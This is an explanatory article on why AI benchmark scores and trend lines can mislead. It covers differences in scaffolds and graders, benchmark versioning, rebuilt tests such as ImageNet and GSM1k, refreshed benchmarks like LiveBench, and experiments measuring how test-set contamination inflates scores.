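If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is 57%. Real gains are usually smaller, because a model tends to fail on the same problems again. A majority vote instead uses the most common of several answers, so no one has to identify the correct try. Ku found that a vote over five answers had no meaningful effect.

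When an agent has to install and run software, its score also depends on the computing resources it is given. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with six allowances of computing resources. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a gap of 6 points between the smallest and largest allowances, too large to attribute to chance. ZenML's summary of the experiment, *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), explains that allowances of up to three times the specified resources mainly prevented crashes. Above that, the extra resources helped agents solve tasks they could not solve before.

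Evaluators usually access a model through a company that runs it, and these companies run models differently. Epoch AI found that some cut answers short or returned empty ones. One ignored the setting for reasoning effort, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. The developer MiniMax reported that its model's score on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, differed by 23 points between two ways of connecting to the model. Epoch also found that companies ran new models less reliably than established ones. A score from the week of release may therefore be too low, and a later test can give a higher score even though the model hasn't changed.

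In tests that use the live web, a model may also find benchmark answers that someone has posted, so evaluators have to keep updating a list of blocked sites, as Epoch AI notes. Rerunning an old model doesn't solve this, because even a model stored in 2024 now searches the web as it is in 2026.

### Two scores for one model

These differences help explain why developers and outside testers publish different scores for the same model. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024. Epoch AI ran the model 16 times and it averaged 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch believes the settings caused the gap but could not say which ones, because developers often don't report their prompt and temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers.

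The gap for OpenAI's o3-mini was wider. OpenAI reported 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, when the model could use the programming language Python. Epoch, which created the benchmark, measured 11%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold, more computing power or a different subset of the problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, was fairly sure that the public could not get the higher performance from the model. OpenAI had also reported 20% for eight tries per problem, so even a chart made only from OpenAI's own numbers would need to state the test conditions. A chart that switched from Epoch's figures to OpenAI's at o3-mini would show a 21-point jump from the change of tester alone.

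### Changing the grader

When answers are free text, the grader is often another language model. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) had two graders mark the same answers from five models to 4,181 olympiad-level mathematics problems. The graders were Omni-Judge, the benchmark's original grader, and OpenAI's newer GPT-5 mini. Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.4% with Omni-Judge and 89.9% with GPT-5 mini, which moved it from third place to first. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 87% with both.

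Two mathematicians then checked 100 of the 338 cases in which the graders disagreed about an answer from GPT-5. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the checked cases that had no faulty problem or answer key, usually because it treated equal expressions as different. For Gemini 3 Pro, the gap between the graders grew from 3.3 points on the easiest quarter of the problems to 12.0 on the hardest. If newer models improve mainly on hard problems, a weak grader can miss some of that progress and make scores appear to level off too early. However, on the hardest quarter, Omni-Judge gave GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking slightly higher scores than the other grader, GPT-5 mini, did.

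A poor grader is easier to fix than most other test conditions. If evaluators have kept the models' answers, they can regrade them all with a better grader, including answers from models that no longer exist.

A new grader can also change what the score means. SWE-bench Verified uses automatic tests to decide whether a repair passes. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review repairs by models from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, and they would have rejected many that had passed the tests. If maintainers reject a growing share of passing repairs, rising test scores overstate the growth in usable repairs.

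### Identical conditions or the best for each model

Anyone who draws a trend has to decide whether to test all models the same way or give each the conditions that suit it best. This choice affects scores on CORE-Bench Hard, where Claude Opus 4.1, the older model, scored 51% with CORE-Agent and, according to the Princeton leaderboard, 42% with Claude Code.

| | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Better of the two |
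|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% | 51% |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | 78% |
| Change | −9 | +36 | +27 |

The 9-point fall is only four of the benchmark's 45 tasks and may be due to chance, but the difference between the columns is far too large for chance to explain. All three changes are correct, but the first two measure the effect of replacing the model and keeping the scaffold, while the third measures what a user gains by choosing the better of the two scaffolds for each model.

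Testing models under identical conditions makes it easier to credit a gain to the model. In Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), for example, every model runs in the same simple scaffold, and the best scored 97% in September. But a modern scaffold requires a model to call tools reliably, and many models from 2023 were not trained to do that. They may fail nearly every task for this reason alone, which makes later progress look larger than it was. An old prompt that requires an immediate answer makes progress look smaller, because it prevents a new model from reasoning. Long reasoning also requires a high token limit. Epoch AI reports that the larger gpt-oss model needs room for more than 32,000 tokens, or word fragments, to take GPQA Diamond properly.

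*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), uses a common setup to chart progress since GPT-4o. CAIS checked the setup by reproducing OpenAI's own result for GPT-5.4. This is good evidence about the recent scores, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4o could use the same setup well. The early scores therefore need a separate check, such as a second run of GPT-4o in a scaffold from 2024.

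Testing models under the best conditions is better for measuring what AI systems could do at a given date, and Epoch AI recommends using leading commercial products for this. The resulting trend combines progress in models with progress in scaffolds and growth in spending. It also tends to understate what old models can do, because their best published scores come from the tools of their own time and few people retest, say, a 2024 model with 2026 methods.

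Taking a model's best score also tends to overstate its true score, because the highest measurement is partly luck. If a model has the same true score in four setups and each measurement has an independent standard error of 2 points, the highest of the four will be about 2 points too high on average. This error is larger for a model tested in ten setups than for one tested in two. It matters for any index that uses each model's best score, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

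The most informative design tests both the older and the newer model in both an old and a new scaffold, as in the table above. It shows how much of a gain depends on the scaffold, but it takes twice as many runs as testing each model once.

### Version numbers

Evaluators need to record when test conditions change. Inspect Evals, for example, gives each task a version such as 3-A. The number goes up after a change that can affect scores, such as a new time limit, prompt, dataset or scoring rule. The letter changes when only the commands for running the task are different. Scores from 3-A are therefore comparable with those from 3-B but may not be comparable with those from 4-B.

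According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch replaced its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026, named the result version 2.0.0 and tested key models again. Scores rose significantly. The default chart now leaves out results from earlier versions, which keeps the change in method from looking like a jump in model ability. This also shortens the record, because Epoch reran only some of the older models. Three smaller updates followed by March. Epoch did not expect them to affect the scores, but it had not measured their effect. NAEP's testers made a similar judgment about small changes in 1986 and were wrong.

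Readers can tell from a new version number that a benchmark has changed, but not how much the change affects scores. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, eight fewer than version 3.0, and Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* page adds that 20 others were revised. The maintainers removed tasks that had become too easy and reset the limits on time, processors and memory. Suppose a model had solved 37 of the old 74 tasks, including all eight that were removed. Their removal would lower its score from 50% to 44% even if nothing else changed. Measuring the effect of the revised tasks and limits requires running the model again.

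Running older code cannot reverse every change to a benchmark. Version 3-A of MLE-bench dropped a competition about right whales because its data was no longer available. Version numbers also cover only the code. Since version 4-B, MLE-bench users can set the processors and memory themselves, so two runs with the same version number can use very different machines.

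## New versions of a test given to old and new models

Even under the same test conditions, two models' scores aren't fairly comparable if only one model saw the questions in training. To measure this effect, researchers write new questions using the original method, run the same models on both sets and compare the drops in score. A model that memorized answers to the old questions should lose more on the new ones than a model that saw neither set.

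Suppose a model trained before the benchmark came out scores 50% on the old items and 46% on the new ones, while a recent model scores 80% and 70%. The early model can't have memorized the old items, so its 4-point drop suggests that the new items are slightly harder. The recent model dropped 10 points, and the additional 6 look like the effect of exposure to the old items. This reasoning assumes that the added difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, which is often false.

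### ImageNet rebuilt

ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, was the main test of image recognition in the 2010s. After almost ten years of competition, researchers worried that they had tuned their models to its particular pictures. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) therefore built second versions of ImageNet and of CIFAR-10, a smaller set of tiny pictures in ten classes.

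For the new ImageNet, the researchers took photographs from Flickr, the site ImageNet's makers had used, with a similar range of upload dates. Online workers looked at grids of 48 pictures and selected those that showed a given object. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is called its selection frequency. The researchers then chose ten pictures for each class so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original, for a total of 10,000 pictures.

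Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The order of the models hardly changed. AlexNet, which became famous for its ImageNet results in 2012, ranked 64th on both versions. The top model on the old pictures came third on the new ones, but its score there and the winner's both rounded to 72.2%.

The newest models lost slightly fewer points than the older ones. They came after the most rounds of tuning, so they should have lost the most if tuning had inflated the scores. The best model on the original test lost 10.7 points, falling from 82.9% to 72.2%, while AlexNet lost 12.5, falling from 56.5% to 44.0%. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were probably harder. To see how much the selection of pictures mattered, they drew two more sets from the same pool. The average score was 3.2 points below the original with pictures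 that at least 70% of workers had selected, and 2.1 points above it with the ten most often selected pictures in each class. All the pictures had correct labels, yet the choice among them changed average scores by about 14 points, as much as the whole range among the convolutional networks that came after AlexNet.

The new pictures were harder, even though their selection frequencies had seemed to match those of the old ones. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop in accuracy to noise in the frequencies used for matching. With only about ten workers per picture, an unclear picture can get a high selection frequency by luck. The new candidates came from a pool with many unclear pictures, whereas ImageNet's makers had already filtered theirs. A new picture that 75% of workers selected was therefore more likely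 to have reached that figure by luck than an ImageNet picture with the same frequency.

Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for this difference, 3.6 points of the 11.7-point average drop remained unexplained, give or take 1.5. The same bias can enter any rebuilt AI benchmark whose makers use a small pilot, such as a handful of human solvers, to match the original's difficulty.

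### Equal drops on unequal scales

Harder items in the new version complicate the comparison even when researchers know about them. Suppose an old model falls from 50% to 40% on the new items and a new model falls from 90% to 80%. Both lost 10 points, which suggests that exposure had no effect. In log-odds, however, the old model lost 0.41 and the new one lost 0.81, which suggests that the new model had an unfair advantage on the old items.

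The right reading depends on how the new items are harder. If every item became harder by the same amount on the log-odds scale, the old model's fall to 40% implies that the new model should have fallen only to about 86%. It scored 80%, so exposure may account for the other 6 points. But if one new item in five is too hard for both models and the rest are like the old items, the old model still falls to 40%, and the new one should fall to 72%. Its 80% is then better than expected. The four scores alone aren't enough to tell which of these happened.

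The ImageNet results have the same ambiguity. The best model lost fewer points than AlexNet, but in log-odds it lost more, 0.62 against 0.50. The finding that newer models suffered less therefore holds only in points. Recht and colleagues themselves found that a stretched scale fits their data better. They used the probit scale, which resembles log-odds, and offered a simple model of how the scores could arise:

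accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Here s is a model's skill, μ is the average difficulty of the pictures, σ is the spread of their difficulty, and Φ converts the result to a share between 0 and 1. Raising μ lowers every model by the same amount on the stretched scale. Raising σ brings the models' scores closer together, with the strongest models falling furthest. New pictures with more varied difficulty could therefore produce the larger log-odds drop even if no model was tuned to the old ones. The larger log-odds drop weakens the case against tuning but doesn't reverse it, especially as harder pictures explain most of the drop in scores.

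For a trend claim, the gain between two models matters more than the drop of either. The published scores allow a comparison of the gains on both versions, from an early method to the best model on the original test:

| Test and earlier model | Gain, original items | Gain, new items |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, from AlexNet | 26.4 points (1.32 in log-odds) | 28.2 points (1.20) |
| CIFAR-10, from random features | 12.8 points (2.34) | 22.4 points (2.06) |

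On CIFAR-10, the gain in percentage points grew by 75%. The best model had scored 98.4% on the original items, and the harder items spread the models' scores out again. In log-odds, the gain shrank by 12% on CIFAR-10 and 9% on ImageNet. Two pairs of models are a small sample, but they suggest that log-odds measure progress more consistently across versions of a test.

### A second set of arithmetic problems

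The risk of exposure is more serious for language models, because developers train them on text from much of the web. GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021, was an obvious candidate for such exposure. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced a counterpart called GSM1k, which researchers at the data company Scale AI built without help from language models.

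Human writers saw three GSM8K problems with a given number of solution steps and wrote a new problem with the same number. Other people then solved the new problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Since models make more mistakes with large numbers, the team also dropped problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 remained.

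The team then checked how closely GSM1k matched GSM8K. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 from GSM1k. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which were trained on data from before GSM8K, each did about equally well on both sets.

These checks are more thorough than those for ImageNet, but they can't rule out a moderate difference in difficulty. If we treat the two timed rounds as independent samples, the difference between them has a margin of error of about 0.8 problems, nearly a fifth of the average. The two early models solve too few such problems to provide much evidence. A test can also be harder for models without being harder for people. On CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues found that people did about as well on the new pictures that were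 hardest for models as they did on the originals.

The models with the largest drops scored 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on GSM1k at almost every size. The leading models of the time lost little or nothing, and several Claude models did slightly better on the new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

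One possible reason is that the leading developers were more careful to keep test items out of their training data. Zhang and colleagues thought it more likely that strong models had learned to solve such problems whether or not they had seen GSM8K. They pointed out that every Mistral model except Mistral Large showed signs of overfitting, and it would be odd for a company to clean the data for only its largest model.

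A trend line through the best models of 2024 therefore needed little correction on GSM8K, while one through small open models could be up to 8 points too high. The first conclusion is less secure because the top models already scored above 95%, where a small fall in score can be a large fall in log-odds. A fall from 97% to 95% lowers the log-odds by 0.53, more than a fall from 50% to 40% does. The team promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, so its questions, like those of GSM8K, may be in the training data of models trained after publication.

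### Rewritten questions and new exams in 2026

Altering some old items takes less work than writing over a thousand new ones, and it can also serve as a check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes doing this with CharXiv Reasoning, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers. Anthropic searched its training data, found most of the benchmark's question-and-answer pairs there, and then rewrote 100 items by hand. A question about the second-highest line in a chart might become one about the second-lowest, which changes the answer but keeps the difficulty about the same.

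Claude Mythos Preview, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the rewritten items than on the originals. Anthropic concluded that memorization was unlikely to have contributed meaningfully to its model's score. The result rules out a large effect, but a higher score on unseen items suggests that the rewrites were somewhat easier. If they were 5 points easier and memorization had added 3 points on the originals, the models would still have scored 2 points higher on the rewrites. A score of 85% on 100 items also has a margin of error of about 7 points, although comparing each item with its own rewrite should narrow the margin for the difference between the two scores.

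An older model that had never seen the benchmark would have helped separate the two effects, but the check covered three models that were all current in April 2026. It therefore supports their scores better than it supports the trend, in which Claude's score without tools rose from 61.5% with Opus 4.6 to 86.1% with Mythos Preview.

Some tests are hard to rewrite. Many images from MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of illustrated exam questions, had also turned up in the training data, but variants of similar difficulty were easy to make for only a few of its questions. Anthropic decided that scores on such a small, unrepresentative subset would be misleading and left the benchmark out of the card. A chart of MMMU-Pro scores from Anthropic's cards therefore has a gap where that card's score would be.

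Annual exams provide new problems without anyone having to write them for AI. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place in March, after the end of Mythos Preview's training data. The model scored 97.6%, compared with 42.3% for Opus 4.6 on the same problems. Because the problems were new, contamination can't explain the 55-point lead. But the lead is specific to that year's exam, which had only six problems. Comparing a 2025 model's score on the 2025 exam with a 2026 model's score on the 2026 exam would mix progress with any change in the problems.

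Anthropic also used Opus 4.6 as a reference point for the grading. MathArena, an outside group that tests models on mathematics contests, had given the model 47.0%, so Anthropic's grading was probably a little stricter.

### Benchmarks that keep replacing their items

Rebuilding a test once helps only until the new items leak. A held-out refresh replaces a benchmark's items with new, unpublished ones, and some maintainers do this on a schedule. White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) drew the questions in *LiveBench* from recent competitions, papers, news articles and datasets. At each update, they retire about a sixth of the questions, giving priority to the oldest tasks and those on which current models score highest. They write replacements from newer material, test the models on them and keep the new questions private for a month. At that rate, the whole set is replaced in about six months.

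The models ranked in almost the same order after each of two updates to the test, with rank correlations above 0.997. The first update added 90 questions to the existing 910, and the second replaced 132 of the 1,000. Because most of the questions stayed the same, these correlations are weaker evidence for stable rankings than they seem.

The average score of the models included throughout fell by about 1.2%. White and colleagues intended this, since they want the benchmark to become harder as models improve. But as a result, an unchanged model tends to score lower with each update, and a line through the best published score at each date understates progress.

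Updates can also change what the benchmark covers. *Position* (2026) reports seven categories on the LiveBench board, which originally had six. The score is an average of the category averages, so adding a seventh category reduces the weight of each old one from a sixth to a seventh. OpenAI's o1-preview led the board in 2024 with 64.7%, but that score was based on a different mix of tasks.

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) keeps old problems and records the date of each one. The paper uses 511 problems from programming contests held between May 2023 and May 2024. An evaluator counts only problems from after a model's training cut-off, the date at which its training data ends. If the developer hasn't published a cut-off, the evaluator uses the model's release date. A fair comparison of two models uses only problems newer than both cut-offs.

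The date at which scores drop can also show that a model saw earlier problems in training. A DeepSeek model scored sharply lower on LeetCode contest problems published from September 2023 onward, the month the model was released. GPT-4o's scores dropped on problems from November 2023, its stated training cut-off. If the contests had become harder, both models' scores should have dropped in the same month. This comparison is more convincing than a single before-and-after difference because it doesn't require matching old and new problems.

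Few problems are newer than a recent model's cut-off, though. The collection grew by about 39 problems a month, so a score near 50% on two months of problems has a margin of error of about 11 points. The problems must also be the right difficulty for the models. Jain and colleagues left out the hardest ones because even the best models of 2024 solved almost none of them. If the maintainers keep that limit as models improve, the benchmark saturates, but if they raise it, the new problems are harder than the old ones.

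### Hardt's case for rankings

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt relies on Recht and colleagues' result to argue that model rankings are the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks. His reason is that rankings usually carry over from one dataset to another, while accuracy scores don't, even when the datasets are similar. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested whether rankings carry over to a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately very different. They trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, and the designs ranked exactly as they had on ImageNet.

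The same pattern appears when the graders change instead of the items. For *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific requests, three language models graded 1,602 runs from nine models. The graders' rankings had an agreement of 0.955, where 1 means identical. However, two graders gave two of the nine models an average above 8, while the third gave none an average that high. The date when models first reached 8 would therefore depend on the grader.

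The evidence for language models is more mixed. Some models scored 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K and others scored no lower, a difference large enough to reverse the order of two models with similar GSM8K scores. Jain and colleagues also found a group of models, mainly fine-tuned open ones, that did well on the older coding benchmark HumanEval but not on LiveCodeBench. Language models differ in how much test-like material they were trained on, whereas ImageNet-era models were trained on the same pictures.

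In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) ranked 61 open models, none larger than 14 billion parameters, on 24 benchmarks. The average agreement between two benchmarks was 0.52 on Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. If no models tie, this means that two benchmarks put about 76% of pairs of models in the same order. Even the two mathematics benchmarks agreed at only 0.55. When the researchers first gave every model the same extra training for each test, the average rose to 0.76, or about 88% of pairs.

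Hardt's argument therefore holds only if the models have prepared for the test to a similar degree. Hardt accepts this in the essay, and adds that combining many tasks into one ranking makes the ranking less stable. Adding weak models to such a benchmark can even change the order of the strongest ones. By October 2026, Hardt considered AI benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

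CIFAR-10 showed that the size of a gain is less stable than the ranking of the models, but results on the rebuilt tests suggest that claims about trends may still hold. On ImageNet, the gain in points changed by 7% between versions, even though every score fell by more than 10 points.

### When the old model no longer runs

When a benchmark's questions are replaced, scores stay comparable over time only if evaluators also run the old models on the new questions. Suppose model A scored 60% on a benchmark's June questions, and the newer model B scores 66% on its December questions. The published scores rise by 6 points. An evaluator then runs A on the December questions and gets 54%, so the gain on the same unseen questions is 12 points. This comparison is valid whether A's score fell because the new questions are harder or because A had memorized some of the June answers.

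If A is no longer available, the evaluator can't make this correction. A's stored answers can be regraded with a new grader, but they don't cover the new questions. LiveBench's maintainers planned to keep only 40 to 50 models on the board, with about two versions from each family, to keep each update affordable. A model that leaves the board has no score on later questions unless someone else runs it.

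Models tested on different versions can be compared by adding up the gaps between them, but the total can be off because a gap can change size between versions. If B beat A by 5 points on one version and C beat B by 5 points on the next, C seems to be 10 points better than A. On Recht and colleagues' fitted line for CIFAR-10, however, a gap of 5 points on the old pictures became about 8.5 on the new ones.

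Another way to estimate A's score on the new items is to test models from the same period that still run, usually those with downloadable weights. Suppose these models score 8 points lower on the new items, 5 because the items are harder and 3 because the models had memorized some old ones. If A had memorized nothing, it would have fallen only from 60% to 55%, but subtracting the full 8 points gives an estimate of 52%. This would overstate every newer model's gain over A by 3 points. Such an error is realistic because, in the GSM1k results, the models that lost the most included many open ones, while the leading commercial models lost little.

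A model can also change while its name stays the same. The 2024 LiveBench results list three dated versions of GPT-4o:

| Version of GPT-4o | LiveBench score |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 52.6% |
| August 2024 | 53.8% |
| November 2024 | 50.6% |

A chart labeled only "GPT-4o" could use any version of the model as its starting point, and the versions' scores differ by up to 3.2 points. The latest version scored the lowest, so an evaluator who reruns the model currently available under the old name may overstate the progress since then.

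Sometimes the cause of a change in scores is unknown. In February 2026, Anthropic tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench and matched its reported scores. By April, Anthropic struggled to reproduce them and left the model out of a comparison that used new time limits. Google may have changed the model or how it runs, or the test setup may have changed. An outsider who can use a model only through its developer's service is unlikely to find out which.

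A published result can be impossible to reproduce if no one keeps the code. Recht and colleagues wanted to include Fisher vectors, the leading approach to ImageNet before neural networks, but found no public program that reached the published accuracy. They wrote their own, which scored 17 points below the published result on the measure that allows five guesses per picture. A trend that starts from their version would show 17 points more progress than one that starts from the published score.

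## Experiments that control what models were trained on

A rebuilt test gives a clean measure of exposure only if its new items are exactly as hard as the old ones. Researchers can avoid this requirement by training a model themselves and deciding which benchmark items go into its training data. If they choose those items at random, the seen and unseen items are equally hard on average, so any score gap too large to be chance must come from exposure.

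### How many copies it takes

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues pooled the questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks. They kept 10,000 questions out of the training data and scattered 4, 12, 32 or 144 copies of each of the others through it. Their models had between 124 million and 1.6 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each model in the table trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that a 2022 study of the Chinchilla model recommended for a fixed computing budget.

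| Parameters | Never seen | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42% | 48% | 57% | 81% | 96% |
| 350 million | 45% | 56% | 70% | 89% | 96% |
| 774 million | 49% | 65% | 81% | 93% | 96% |
| 1.6 billion | 52% | 68% | 82% | 92% | 95% |

Test questions in the training data can change the gap between two models' scores even when both models saw the same number of copies. On unseen questions, the largest model scores 10 points higher than the smallest. With four copies of each question in the training data, the gap grows to 19 points, because larger models gain more from the same copies. With 144 copies, every model scores near the maximum and the gap disappears. Depending on the number of copies, leaked questions can therefore make the trend across models of increasing size too steep or too flat.

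Training on more text weakens the effect of the planted copies. With 12 copies of each question, the smallest model gained 18 points when it trained on twice the Chinchilla amount of text, but nothing measurable at 15 times the Chinchilla amount. The researchers also planted all the copies in one early stretch of training and then continued with clean text. After training on about five times the Chinchilla amount of fresh text, the model did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on new ones. Some of the advantage remained when they repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of using fresh text.

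*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated this experiment and also found forgetting, but the effect of 144 copies was still statistically significant after the same amount of further training. Large numbers of copies may therefore have a lasting effect.

Bordt and colleagues also added four copies of four benchmarks to the training data of a partly trained version of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Its scores rose by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, the model had lost 87% of that gain, leaving about 2 points.

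One cause of forgetting is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. If the learning rate γ and the decay setting λ stay constant, the direct contribution of one update shrinks after n further steps to this fraction of its original size:

(1 − γλ)^n

With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, about 5% is left after 100,000 steps. Bordt and colleagues found that their small model forgot even faster than the formula implied, so they used the formula to estimate forgetting in training runs too expensive to repeat. They concluded that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Meta's Llama 3 405B the first 10%. The Llama estimate assumes a decay setting of 0.1, and a leak in the remaining 90% of that run could still matter.

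### Written answers and later training

Models need to see more copies of a test to memorize written solutions than to memorize choices among short answers. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 344 million parameters on text containing 0 to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. Up to 10 copies barely changed the scores, but about 100 copies raised them to near the maximum.

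The gains from contamination disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. These models were so small that, without contamination, they solved almost none of the problems. They could memorize solutions but had little chance of learning the methods, so the result may not hold for larger models. Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40.

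Most models now go through further training after pretraining, the long first stage on general text. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate worked answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and gets a reward for correct ones. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, tested how both methods change the effect of benchmark data leaked during pretraining. They took two versions of each of four models, with up to 4 billion parameters, and continued their pretraining for 25 billion tokens. Within the first 2 billion tokens, one version trained on five copies of GSM8K and five of MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, while the other trained on neither benchmark.

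By the end of pretraining, the contaminated models had almost no advantage over the clean ones. After both versions trained on the benchmarks' official practice problems, which contained no test items, the advantage returned and exceeded 2 points in nearly every case. A developer who checks for inflated scores only at the end of pretraining can therefore miss a leak that inflates scores after later training.

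After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated models' larger advantage appeared only on the leaked tests. After reinforcement learning, they also did better on two tests that had not leaked, GSMPlus and HumanEval. Kocyigit and Yildirim conclude that reinforcement learning turned some of the leaked material into general skill. GSMPlus is weaker evidence for this than HumanEval because it consists of altered GSM8K questions, and remembering the originals could help. The gaps are also small, and their error bars don't include the variation between training runs.

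A leak late in training leaves little time for forgetting. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after three kinds of fine-tuning:

| Fine-tuning data | Average score on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 15,000 clean examples | 42.5% |
| 10,000 clean examples and three copies of all six benchmarks | 53.3% |
| 1.2 million clean examples | 61.2% |

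The leak added 10.8 points, but a large increase in clean training added 18.7, so the size of a jump is poor evidence of whether a developer leaked the test. The gain from a late leak can also be modest. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of English and French models, including an 8-billion-parameter model that was deliberately given benchmark data in the last stage of training. Its scores rose less than expected, and the paper suggests that the other training data limited the memorization.

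*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) treats a leaked item as an anchor that has become easier for some test takers. It compares a model's results on original and paraphrased versions of the same items, and checks this method on 74 fine-tuned models whose exposure is known. As the title indicates, contamination mostly affects the level of scores, which matters more for claims about trends than for claims about rankings.

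### Practice that carries over to unseen items

Leaked items can also raise scores on items that did not leak. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) replaced 5% of a set of training examples with 500 semantic duplicates of MBPP tasks (the same content in different wording). It then tested the models on the original versions of those tasks and on other MBPP tasks.

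| Model | Gain on tasks with duplicates in training | Gain on other MBPP tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points |
| Olmo-3-7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |

The last figure partly reflects a decline in the comparison model, whose score on the other tasks fell from 57.4% to 51.0% as training continued.

Comparing old items with new ones in the same style, as GSM1k does, would detect only the difference between the two columns, about 3 to 6 points. The other 10 or 11 points would look like ability. Refreshing a benchmark with held-out items has the same limitation if the new items resemble the old ones.

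When developers check training data, they often look for copied benchmark items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench, looking for shared passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Such a check can find copied tasks, but training data that passes may still give a model practice with the same kind of task.

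### Giving every model the same preparation

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured how much apparent progress comes from training on material that resembles a benchmark's tasks but doesn't contain its items. They call this training on the test task and don't regard it as cheating. Developers began to report such practices in late 2023, such as adding questions and answers to pretraining data or choosing the data mix by its effect on benchmark scores.

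The study compared 56 base models, which had been through pretraining but no official fine-tuning. It split them into those trained before and after November 2023 and fitted this equation to their scores:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is a model's accuracy, and r is the accuracy from guessing. C is the computation used in pretraining, estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens. Models score at chance until log C reaches c, and above that point α sets how fast accuracy rises. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is how much more accurate newer models are on average at equal computation.

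Newer models led older ones by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model on the same additional data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K, and tested the models again. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and the lead shrank to within half a point of zero on both tests. The researchers also tested the models on five harder benchmarks, without adapting the training data to them.

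| Benchmark | Newer models' lead | Lead after equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | within 0.5 of zero |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | within 0.5 of zero |
| GPQA | 1.4 points | within 0.2 of zero |
| MuSR (reasoning) | 1.5 points | about zero |
| BBH (reasoning) | 2.5 points | 1.5 points |
| MMLU Pro | 3.6 points | 2.4 points |
| MATH, hardest level | 1.6 points | 1.3 points |

On MMLU Pro and MATH, most of the lead remained and was statistically significant, possibly because the practice didn't fit these tests well. MMLU Pro has ten options per question, whereas most practice questions had four. On a four-option version of MMLU Pro, equal practice reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant.

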